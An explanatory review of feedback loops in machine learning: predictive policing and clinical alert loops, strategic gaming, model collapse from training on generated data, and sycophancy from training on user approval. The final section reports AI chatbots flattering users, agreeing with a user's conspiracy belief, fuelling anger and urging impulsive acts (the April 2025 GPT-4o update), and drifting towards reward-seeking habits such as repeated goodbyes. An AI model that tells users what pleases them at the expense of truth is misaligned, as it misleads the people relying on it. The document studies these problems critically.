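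All these results are proofs about an idealised system, and Hardt does not estimate $b$ for a real platform. The proofs assume a linear influence (or one that the loss function makes linear), unlimited data in every round and, most importantly, a signal that the model does not affect. Without that signal, and with $b = 1$, the prediction would stay at its starting value, always accurate but uninformative. A recommender system that changes what its users like may be altering the signal. The proofs also require every kind of input to keep appearing in the data, but many systems are designed in ways that prevent this.

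### When the model decides which outcomes are recorded

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Fybish and Susnjak give lending as an example of a loop in which past predictions determine which cases enter the training data. The loop corrects some errors but preserves others. If the model overestimates how likely taxi drivers are to repay, the bank lends to them, some default, and retraining on those defaults corrects the estimate. If the model underestimates it, the bank turns them all down and gets no repayment data that would reveal the error. This can happen without any change in people's ability to repay, whereas in the watch-time example the prediction altered the outcome.

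In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed a mathematical model of software that sends one police officer to either of two areas each day. The software is meant to divide patrols between the areas in proportion to their crime. An urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B, in proportion to the crimes on record. Each day the software draws a ball, sends the officer to that area, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

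If both areas have the same crime rate, the fair split is half and half, but the share of red balls instead settles at a random value. The distribution of that value depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. With one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely, so there is a 20 percent chance that one area or the other ends up with more than nine-tenths of the patrols. With 600 red and 400 black balls, the share stays close to 60 percent permanently. Collecting more data therefore does not remove an old bias in the records, because the officer finds more crime in A simply by going there more often.

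If the crime rates differ at all, the area with more crime gets every patrol in the mathematical limit, but approaching that limit can take extremely long. Ensign and colleagues give the example of two areas, A and B, with rates of 10 and 11 percent. A's record grows on average in proportion to the 10/11th power of B's, so if the areas start with equal records and no records expire, B's record has to grow by a factor of about 31 billion before B gets 90 percent of the patrols. With rates this close, chance and the starting records matter far more in any real city than the difference in rates. The loop is faster where the rates differ more or where old records expire, as they do in software that trains on a recent window.

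Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive from both areas wherever the officer goes. If the true crime rate is 11 percent in B and 10 percent in the other area, and reports and discoveries both match those rates and count equally, B receives 53.6 percent of the patrols under Ensign and colleagues' formula, compared with a fair share of 52.4 percent. Reports therefore remove nearly all of the distortion in this case.

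The correction is to discard records of discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit the area. Suppose that areas A and B both have a crime rate of 10 percent and the software sends 900 of 1,000 patrols to A and the rest to B. Police discover 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The software then drops 90 percent of the records from A and 10 percent of those from B, which leaves nine from each. Giving records less weight as the patrol rate rises would have the same effect without discarding data. This weighting is a form of the importance weighting used for covariate shift, and it also fails without overlap, because an area with no patrols has no discoveries to weight.

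Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on Oakland data that Lum and Isaac had assembled for an earlier study. One neighbourhood had 609 recorded drug incidents and another had 7, although health surveys implied that drug use was almost two-thirds as common in the second as in the first. When the uncorrected urn was updated only with crimes that patrols discovered, it ended up sending every patrol to the first neighbourhood, whose fair share was 61 percent. When reported crimes are included at equal weight, their formula gives 66 percent. The corrected urn approached the fair share in both cases. They also ran the prediction method of PredPol, a commercial program, in 300 one-year simulations. Its patrol rates varied greatly between runs. After the correction, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the right value.

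None of these results comes from measuring real patrols. The 2018 survey *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* says that researchers have noted such loops in deployed predictive policing. But Lum and Isaac, whose work Ensign and colleagues build on, modelled what would happen if Oakland used PredPol. The simulations also treat estimated drug use as actual drug use and assume that crime reports match it. Ensign and colleagues warn that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, and that their correction might not work if reports don't match actual crime.

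### Clinical alerts that remove their own evidence

Hospitals record outcomes for nearly all their patients, but a model's alerts can change those outcomes. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same worrying test results and 400 of them would die under ordinary care. The model estimates their risk of death at 40 percent, and the hospital sends an alert for any risk above 30 percent. The alerts lead to treatment that halves the deaths to 200. The developers retrain the model on these records, and it then estimates a 20 percent risk for similar patients, so no alert goes out and 400 in every 1,000 die. After another retraining, the estimate returns to 40 percent and the alerts resume.

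No stable model exists here, because retraining on the resulting outcomes lowers a score that is above the threshold and raises one that is below it. A tiny change in the score near the threshold changes the outcomes of all these patients at once, so the model's influence on the data is far too strong to meet the convergence condition. The 20 percent prediction is correct for patients who receive treatment, but using it to decide who needs treatment is a mistake, because that decision depends on the risk without treatment.

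Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this loop with the records of 130,000 intensive-care patients from two hospital systems. They divided the records into ten periods and trained a model on one period to predict deaths. To simulate its use in the next period, they changed the recorded outcome of some correctly flagged patients from death to survival, then retrained the model. Even when only 5 percent of correct alerts prevented a death, the model's specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining, at a threshold meant to catch 90 percent of deaths. This means that, for every 1,000 patients who would survive anyway, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

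That is a surprisingly large effect for so few changed records, and successful treatment may not explain all of it. To simulate neglect, Vaid and colleagues also relabelled as deaths 1 percent of the patients whom the model had correctly cleared. If a tenth of patients die, this relabelling adds about four deaths per 1,000 patients, roughly as many as the alerts prevent at the 5 percent setting. The added deaths are hard to predict because these patients look healthy, so a model that must catch 90 percent of all deaths has to lower its threshold and accept many more false alarms. Specificity also fluctuated widely between periods. Averaged over all the retrainings, it fell from 0.60 to 0.48, and making the alerts ten times as effective lowered it only to 0.41.

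A deployed model can also harm new models that have never been used, and their developers might not know that the deployed model exists. In another simulation, alerts from a model that predicts kidney injury prevented some injuries and therefore some later deaths. Vaid and colleagues then trained a new model on the altered records to predict deaths. When half of the correct kidney alerts worked, the training data lost 185 of its 1,074 deaths, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

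One remedy is to record which patients staff treated because of an alert, then either give the model that information or leave those patients out of the retraining data. In the simulations, this only partly restored performance. Leaving out treated patients removes many of the sickest ones from the data. Including the treatment as an input works only if staff ignore some alerts. Otherwise the data contain no untreated patients with the same symptoms, and the model can't learn what the risk is without treatment.

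Job centres face the same conflict between helping people and learning about them. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses German employment records to study models that predict who will stay unemployed. People with a high predicted risk get a place in a training course. The paper proves an upper limit on how much worse such a model can perform across the whole country than on the sample it learned from. The limit rises as the model's predictions send more people to courses. It describes the worst case, so the actual drop in performance may be much smaller.

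A false alert can also cause the outcome it predicts. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a hospital where a false prediction of death leads doctors to give palliative care instead of treatment, so the patient dies. The false alarm then looks correct in the records, and the model retrained on them raises more false alarms. Using data on 31,269 intensive-care stays, they found that false alarms kept rising over 50 updates as the model's threshold moved further into the group who would have survived. The AUC stayed flat because the model still ranked patients in almost the same order.

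In that simulation, a model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated did better over the following two decades than one retrained every year. Without the feedback loop, the retrained model was clearly better. Training on only the most recent year of data helps a model adapt quickly to a new records system, but here it was among the worst choices because it discarded older records that the model had not influenced. These results come from an extreme case in which doctors trust every alert and every false alert is fatal. Adam and colleagues found that the effect was considerably weaker when doctors were sceptical.

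Retrained models thus tend to underestimate risk when earlier alerts were successful and overestimate it when they were self-confirming. A hospital could have both problems in different groups of patients, and the model's average predicted risk might still look right.

There is much less evidence from working hospitals. According to the 2018 review, nobody had yet observed feedback loops of this kind in healthcare. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, examined the stored predictions of two models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one for readmissions and one for suicidal behaviour. For the readmission model, the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions was steady for two and a half years and then perhaps began to fall, which could mean that care had improved or that the model had become less accurate.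 For the model of suicidal behaviour, the number of patients whom staff would have to screen to find one true case jumped from about 19 to 136 in one month. The hospital had started applying the model to a much broader group of patients, and in the original group the figure was still 22.

Neither record shows a model that had unlearned a risk. Davis and colleagues expect the problem wherever an alert system works and its operators update it on the results, but they call for research on how to distinguish it from ordinary dataset shift. The mechanism is hard to doubt, because any treatment that works changes the recorded outcomes. It is unknown how much damage it does in practice, particularly since most clinical models are static and only occasionally retrained.

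### Gaming and real improvement

People can also change their own data once they know or guess what a model rewards, which researchers call strategic classification. Loan applicants, for example, may alter their payment patterns before they apply. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who exaggerates symptoms at discharge because high-risk patients get extra follow-up care. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success.

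Such a change is gaming if it improves the prediction without improving the outcome, and real improvement if the outcome gets better too. Which one it is depends on whether the feature causes the outcome or is only correlated with it. Books on a shelf mostly indicate that a family values learning, so buying a hundred of them will do little for the student, though reading them might help a lot. The model's input is the number of books, which is the same whether or not the student reads them.

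The effect of retraining depends on whether people have changed only what the model measures or have also become more likely to repay. Suppose 95 percent of a bank's borrowers who use little of their credit-card limit repay their loans, compared with 80 percent of heavier users. The bank has 1,000 light users, and 500 heavier users now join them. If the newcomers have only moved their debts to an account that the bank cannot see, they still repay at 80 percent, and the rate among all apparent light users falls to 90 percent. The same input now has a different outcome, which is concept shift, and the retrained model will give light card use less weight. If the newcomers have paid off their debts and now repay at 95 percent, the relation between card use and repayment stays the same. Only the mix of applicants has changed, which is covariate shift, and the bank has gained 500 good customers.

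Part of the harm from gaming falls on the original light users, who look riskier after retraining although their behaviour hasn't changed. Retraining also reduces the reward for gaming, so fewer applicants do it and card use becomes informative again. Depending on how strongly applicants react, the model may settle at a point where some gaming continues, or swing back and forth like the predictions with a negative $b$. Applicants who only want a loan can still change the model, because their records become training data and affect the decisions about everyone who applies later.

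To find out which of the two it is dealing with, a bank could tell a random half of rejected applicants what counted against them and see whether that half repays better later. It would also have to lend to some applicants in the other half to have repayments to compare. Comparing people who recently cut their card use with those who did not would be unreliable, because people who make the effort may be more careful with money anyway.

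## Training on model-generated data

A loan model affects its later training data by changing whether people repay. Models that generate text or images can affect their later training data more directly, because their outputs may become training examples. Repeated training on such data can make a model's outputs less varied and less accurate. Researchers call this model collapse, but they disagree about how likely it is in practice, partly because they define the term differently.

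### How model output enters training data

Some model-generated data enters training sets by accident, because developers collect much of their data from the web, where people also publish model outputs. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes people who let a model tag their photos and then post the tagged photos online, where the model's developers later collect them as training data. It also reports that Google researchers began to watermark their translation model's output because they worried that the model would train on its own translations. *FORTIFAI* (Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that found synthetic content in LAION-5B, a dataset on which many generative models depend.

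Developers also generate training data deliberately. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, explain that unused human data are running short and that synthetic data help fill the gap. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) presents a software framework for generating synthetic data. Neither accidental nor deliberate training on model-generated data requires an attacker, which is one way Xie and Hu distinguish model collapse from poisoning.

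### The simplest case

Suppose the real data follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, and the model is a normal distribution fitted to $n$ samples by maximum likelihood. This method chooses the mean and variance that make the samples most probable:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\hat\mu)^2$$

The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because the fitted mean lies closer to the samples than the true mean does:

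$$\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 = \sum_i (x_i-\hat\mu)^2 + n(\hat\mu-\mu)^2$$

The left side has an expected value of $n\sigma_0^2$. The last term has an expected value of $\sigma_0^2$, because the average of $n$ samples has a variance of $\sigma_0^2/n$. That leaves $(n-1)\sigma_0^2$ for the middle term, so the expected fitted variance is $(1-1/n)\,\sigma_0^2$. If the developer now draws $n$ new samples from the fitted distribution, discards the old ones and fits again, the variance shrinks by the same factor. After $t$ rounds,

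$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 samples a round, about 37 percent of the variance remains after 100 rounds, averaged over many chains of retraining. A few chains with unusually high variance raise that average, and the typical chain keeps only about 13 percent. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when estimating the variance removes the bias and keeps the average at 100 percent, but the typical chain still falls to about 36 percent. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single chain is what matters, because nobody can afford to train a large language model many times and average the results.

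Rare cases disappear first. Suppose a model learns only how often each of several categories occurs, again from 100 examples a round. A category with a 1 percent share has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the first sample, compared with about 1 in 38,000 for a category with a 10 percent share. Once a category is missing from a sample, the model gives it a probability of zero and never generates it again. The normal distribution loses its extremes in a similar way. If the variance falls to 37 percent of its original value and the mean stays the same, the share of values more than three original standard deviations from the mean falls from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million.

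Counting the members of a rare category may not reveal that the model is losing it. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained an image generator on pictures of clothes and bags. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. Random noise in the generated images can cause this by making the classifier mistake other items for bags while blurring the real bags.

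Small samples are an unlikely cause of collapse in large models. With a million samples a round, the formula gives a loss of only 0.01 percent of the variance over 100 rounds. Generating data with a method that favours typical outputs is a greater danger, because taking more samples does not correct the bias. If this bias cuts the variance by 5 percent a round, only about 60 percent is left after ten rounds.

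### The experiment that made collapse famous

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They proved that if a normal distribution is refitted each round to a fixed number of new samples, and the old samples are discarded, its variance shrinks to zero, even when estimated with the unbiased formula. They also proved that its expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that this growing distance comes from random drift in the fitted mean, not from lost variety.

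In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity on such articles from 115 to 34. They then gave the model each passage of 64 text fragments in the training set and had it generate the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and so on.

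Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with architecture, while one five generations later wrote about something "translated into more than 100" languages. But the models did not become useless. Schaeffer and colleagues, who examined an earlier version of the paper, report that perplexity rose at first and then settled about 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. When the training data for each new model also included a random 10 percent of the original text, the damage was minor.

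### Replacement and accumulation

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers do not usually throw away their old data. They compared replacement, where each model trains only on its predecessor's output, with accumulation, where every new batch joins the original data and all earlier batches. For linear regression with $d$ input features, $T$ examples per round and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error after $n$ rounds is

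$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

When batch $i$ arrives, it makes up just $1/i$ of the accumulated data, so its noise adds only $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, replacement has multiplied the first model's error by 100, and accumulation by only 1.63.

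They then trained small language models on a collection of simple children's stories. The models got steadily worse at predicting the original stories when synthetic data replaced the old data, but stayed as good or improved when synthetic data was added to it. Larger datasets alone do not explain this, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the old data with a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one. A generator of molecular structures also stayed stable when data accumulated. A generator of faces was not entirely stable, as its error kept rising slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

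Half a year later, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They studied a single regression on a mixture of real and synthetic examples, where the synthetic answers follow a slightly wrong rule. If $p$ is the synthetic share, $c^2$ the mismatch between the two rules and $n$ now the total number of examples, the error is approximately

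$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

Adding data shrinks the first term but not the second. With 100 features, $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ both equal to 1, and a synthetic share of 10 percent, the error is 0.02 for 10,000 examples and 0.0101 for a million. Discarding the synthetic tenth of those million examples would cut the error to about 0.0001.

Dohmatob and colleagues warn that even 1 percent of synthetic data can cause collapse. But in this example, 1 percent adds only 0.0001 to the error, which hardly matters until there are about a million training examples. In their test on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, synthetic stories made the model improve more slowly as data was added. They expected the improvement to level off eventually, but the experiment did not get that far.

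The two results are compatible. Under accumulation, a model trained on 100 batches is no better than the first model, which trained on one. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that this is not collapse, because the error stays bounded, but it is collapse by the standard of Dohmatob and colleagues, because extra data have stopped helping. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group called this collapse, while another looked at the same chart and called it evidence that accumulation prevents collapse.

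### How much new real data is enough

In all these chains, either no new real data arrived after the start or the researchers fixed the quality of the synthetic data in advance. On the web, people keep writing while models improve. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analysed this case for the normal distribution. Each round adds a batch of $b_t$ samples, of which a share $r_t$ is real, to a pool that then contains $N_{t+1}$ samples. The developer keeps everything and cannot tell real samples from generated ones. The fitted distribution converges to the true one exactly when

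$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\,\frac{b_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

Each term is the fraction of the whole pool made up of real samples from the latest batch. With batches of equal size, the latest batch is roughly $1/t$ of the pool. Keeping 1 percent of each batch real is therefore enough, because the sum of $0.01/t$ is infinite. A real share that falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$ is not enough, even though it stays above 1 percent for the first 9,999 rounds.

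A guarantee about infinitely many rounds can have little practical use. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the error in the fitted mean shrinks as fast as it would with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. Above half, it shrinks more slowly. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data when 90 percent of each batch is synthetic, and about $10^{15}$ times as much at 99 percent. With no new real data, the squared error stays between one and two times its initial value.

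Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on a growing pool of small pictures. The generator improved on its starting point with any constant share of new real pictures, but when that share was small, it stopped improving after some rounds, which the theory does not predict.

In their theory, a constant share of synthetic data does no lasting harm because the generated samples improve as the model does. In the formula of Dohmatob and colleagues, the mismatch never shrinks. Real generators probably fall between these two cases, since they improve but also make errors that more data does not remove. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies such errors in diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. An error from three rounds earlier keeps only 1.6 percent of its original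 weight if half of each round's training data is fresh, but 53 percent if a tenth is fresh. If every round adds at least some minimum error, the total never disappears.

| Study | What happens to old data | New real data | Meaning of collapse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues, theorem | Discarded | None | Rare cases vanish, then most variety | Collapse |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, theorem | Kept | None | Error grows without limit | No collapse |
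| Dohmatob and colleagues | Single training run | Constant share of a growing dataset | More data stop helping | Collapse |
| Turgeman and Tirer | Kept | Some in each round | Model never reaches the true distribution | Depends on the sum above |

### Selecting and checking generated data

Developers rarely train on everything a model produces, so the effect also depends on what they keep. Turgeman and Tirer calculate that, with a pool of a million samples and 90 to 95 percent of each batch synthetic, perfect detection of the generated samples would help about as much as a thousandfold increase in real data. But detection is still unreliable. Shabgahi and colleagues avoid the need for it by training the model without any text fragments to which it already assigns a very high probability. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to their own output, so this mostly removes generated text.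 In their tests, models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing.

Another approach is to select more varied training data. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, found that image generators trained on their predecessors' output gradually shifted from making new pictures to copying their training data. The generated pictures grew more alike with each round, which made them easier to memorise. Training each round on a more varied subset of the data slowed the shift towards copying.

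Checking can add information that the model lacks. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems correctly, and a checker accepts every correct solution and 5 percent of the wrong ones. Of the 62 solutions that pass, 97 percent are correct. But checking for correctness does not preserve variety. If a set has equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and the model solves 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones, only one in ten of the correct solutions will be for a hard problem. Developers can compensate by having the model try the hard problems more often.

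Model-generated data can also cause lasting damage when statisticians use it to select variables. Before fitting a model to thousands of variables, they often keep only those most strongly related to the outcome. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows that when a model supplies the outcomes, this step can discard variables that matter. In data on 71 samples with 4,088 gene measurements each, the selection drifted away from the variables that would have been chosen using real outcomes. Later training on the selected variables cannot recover what the discarded ones would have added. Keeping old data prevents this loss only if the relevant variables still rank highly in the combined data.

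### When a loop amplifies a bias

Feedback can also strengthen a particular bias. Taori and Hashimoto analysed a dataset that grows each round by $m$ examples with human labels and $k$ with labels from the current model. If each newly trained model is at most $\delta$ more biased than its training data, the bias never moves further from its original level than

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

When the model labels 80 percent of the new examples, this limit is five times $\delta$, regardless of the number of rounds. The human labels limit the effect of the feedback loop, much as the stable signal does in Hardt's analysis of retraining.

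The size of $\delta$ depends on how the model chooses its answers. Suppose two-thirds of the women in a set of hospital photos are nurses and the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always picks the more probable label labels them all as nurses. If it labels 80 percent of the new photos, the share of nurses in the training data climbs towards 93 percent. A model that picks labels at random in proportion to their probability keeps the share at two-thirds, but it gets only 56 percent of the labels right, compared with 67 percent for the first model.

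In their experiments, an image classifier trained on a set in which half the pictures showed dogs remained stable. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80 percent of the new labels, its share of dog predictions had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. A model that described people's activities was unstable. In categories where about 70 percent of the people were women, the first model already predicted that 90 percent were women, and after 16 rounds the prediction had risen to 97 percent. In categories with mostly men, the predicted share of men also rose.

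Language models were more stable when they drew each word at random from the probable ones than when they used beam search, which looks for the most probable text as a whole. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with random drawing and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. Shumailov and colleagues also used beam search, which may have caused part of the narrowing they observed.

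### Deployed models

No published study seems to have traced a deployed model's decline to training on generated data. Laboratory experiments mostly train small models repeatedly on their own output, while the web contains text from many models and people. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that using a mixture of models reduces the damage. Developers have also been expanding their datasets rather than replacing them, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. Meta trained the first version of its Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and the third on 15 trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic forecasts rest on unrealistic assumptions, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously.

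New models have continued to improve, which is good evidence that there has been no general collapse so far. It is much weaker evidence about rare cases, such as uncommon dialects or obscure diseases, because average scores can hide a decline in them. More computing power and better training methods could also hide some of the harm.

Because collapse requires new training, users would see it only as a difference between versions, which could have many other causes. To isolate the effect, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with generated text and one without, and compare them on rare cases. This would require identifying the generated text, which is difficult. The developer could instead train the second model only on text from before language models became common, but that model's knowledge would also be older, so any difference between the two could be due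 to the age of the data rather than collapse.

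## User approval as a training signal

Fresh human data can protect a model from collapse, but human feedback has its own biases. Many developers train language models partly on signs of user approval, such as a thumbs-up. This could lead to sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. The argument is that approval is an imperfect sign of quality and training makes a model do more of whatever earns approval, so repeated training widens the gap between approval and quality. There is good evidence that approval is an imperfect sign and that training can raise it, but whether the gap keeps growing depends on how developers retrain.

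### How well approval tracks quality

Training a model against a reward model is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested how often reward models favour agreement with a mistake. They added a wrong belief to factual questions, for example by having the user tentatively suggest a false answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and several public reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

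On most questions, the reward models scored truthful answers higher. Clicks from users may be more biased towards agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they are more likely to believe the mistake in the question.

Some evidence from real users supports this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In the worst cases, Claude agreed that a user was the victim of a conspiracy. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations they sampled were this severe. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average.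 People choose which conversations to rate, and some that they liked may have done no harm, so the ratings do not show how often approval is a mistake.

User approval carries some information. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to an answer. New users who gave hearts to a 10 percentage point higher share of answers on their first day had 8 percent higher odds of still being active a week later. But a reward model trained to predict hearts was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

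### What training on approval does

Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly when training increases agreement with users' mistakes. Developers usually train a model to get high rewards but penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, this multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a factor that grows with its reward $r$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

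Here $\beta$ is the strength of the training, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the old model agrees with the user's mistake with probability $p$, the change is

$$p_{\text{new}} - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $m_{\text{agree}}$ and $m_{\text{correct}}$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing and the correcting answers. Agreement rises only if $m_{\text{agree}}$ is larger. With weak training, this nearly always means that agreeing answers have the higher average reward. With strong training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can be enough.

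If the factor for an agreeing answer is twice the factor for a correction, a model that agreed 20 percent of the time will then agree 33 percent of the time. If the reward favours corrections by the same ratio, agreement falls to 11 percent. Training on approval can therefore make a model more sycophantic on some questions and less sycophantic on others. Shapira and colleagues found this pattern when they had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the rest.

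A reward model may give corrections a higher average reward than agreement even if raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with each of ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections 60 percent of the time, but to the tenth, which is unusually clear, only 1 percent of the time. Overall, they choose the agreeing answer in 54 percent of comparisons. However, reward models typically use the logarithm of the odds, and on that scale the agreeing answer loses more against the tenth correction (−4.6) than it gains against the other nine combined (+0.4 each). The corrections therefore get the higher average reward.

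Han and colleagues tested approval training on real users. They took a reward that already covered helpfulness and safety and added the predicted chance that a user would click a heart on the answer. They then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. A small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent and lowered helpfulness scores from a separate reward model by 4 percent. A weight three times as large raised the rate of hearts by 28 percent and lowered helpfulness scores by 16 percent. Only about one answer in 1,000 gets a heart, so the 28 percent increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The training changed the tone of answers for all users to suit the few who click hearts.

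As a side effect, it also made the model say "bye" more often. Users often left a heart as they ended a conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The share of such answers rose from 0.72 percent to 2.0 percent with the small weight and 2.8 percent with the large one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still writing.

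This experiment compared different strengths of training, not successive rounds. In theory, a small effect in each round can become large over many rounds. If a model agrees with a mistake in one answer out of 1,000 and each round doubles the odds, it would agree in about two out of 1,000 after the first round, which is easy to overlook, and in about half after ten rounds. This assumes that every round starts from the previous model and that the reward never changes.

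### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of approval training going wrong is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

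The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. For example, suppose the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing answer, while the thumbs signal scores it 1.5 points below. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the correction is ahead by 0.5 points. If the weights are equal, it is behind by 0.25 points, so the model learns to agree even though neither signal's scores have changed.

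This explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and reports no experiment that left out the thumbs signal. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of training, so the weight given to this feedback may have mattered more than its presence.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and in A/B tests the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users. But the A/B test measured approval, and a model that has learned to win approval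 should do well on it whether or not its answers are good.

The sycophancy appeared with a single update and largely disappeared when OpenAI withdrew it, so the episode does not by itself show gradual change. Sycophancy could still have been increasing before that update, since OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its account contains no figures that could show a trend.

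OpenAI also describes this stage of training as starting from a pre-trained base model. If so, a new version would not automatically inherit a bias from the previous version's weights, unlike in the ten-round calculation. The bias would have to return through the data, for instance if developers trained the new version on the old one's flattering answers. Updates can also reduce sycophancy, as the change in gpt-5-chat-latest between August and October 2025 suggests.

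Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common in the ratings data for Claude from late 2024 to late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of new models, but Sharma and colleagues are unsure of its cause. Different people may have started to leave feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more and ask it more personal questions.

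### Fifteen versions at Meta

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is a much longer record of repeated training. It describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters for users to chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two answers. User reactions played a smaller part. Meta released eight of the versions after the public launch in July 2024 and compared each with its predecessor in a seven-day A/B test. The tests measured engagement breadth (how regularly people used the product) and engagement depth (how much they used it if they used it at all). Seven of the eight versions improved on both measures.

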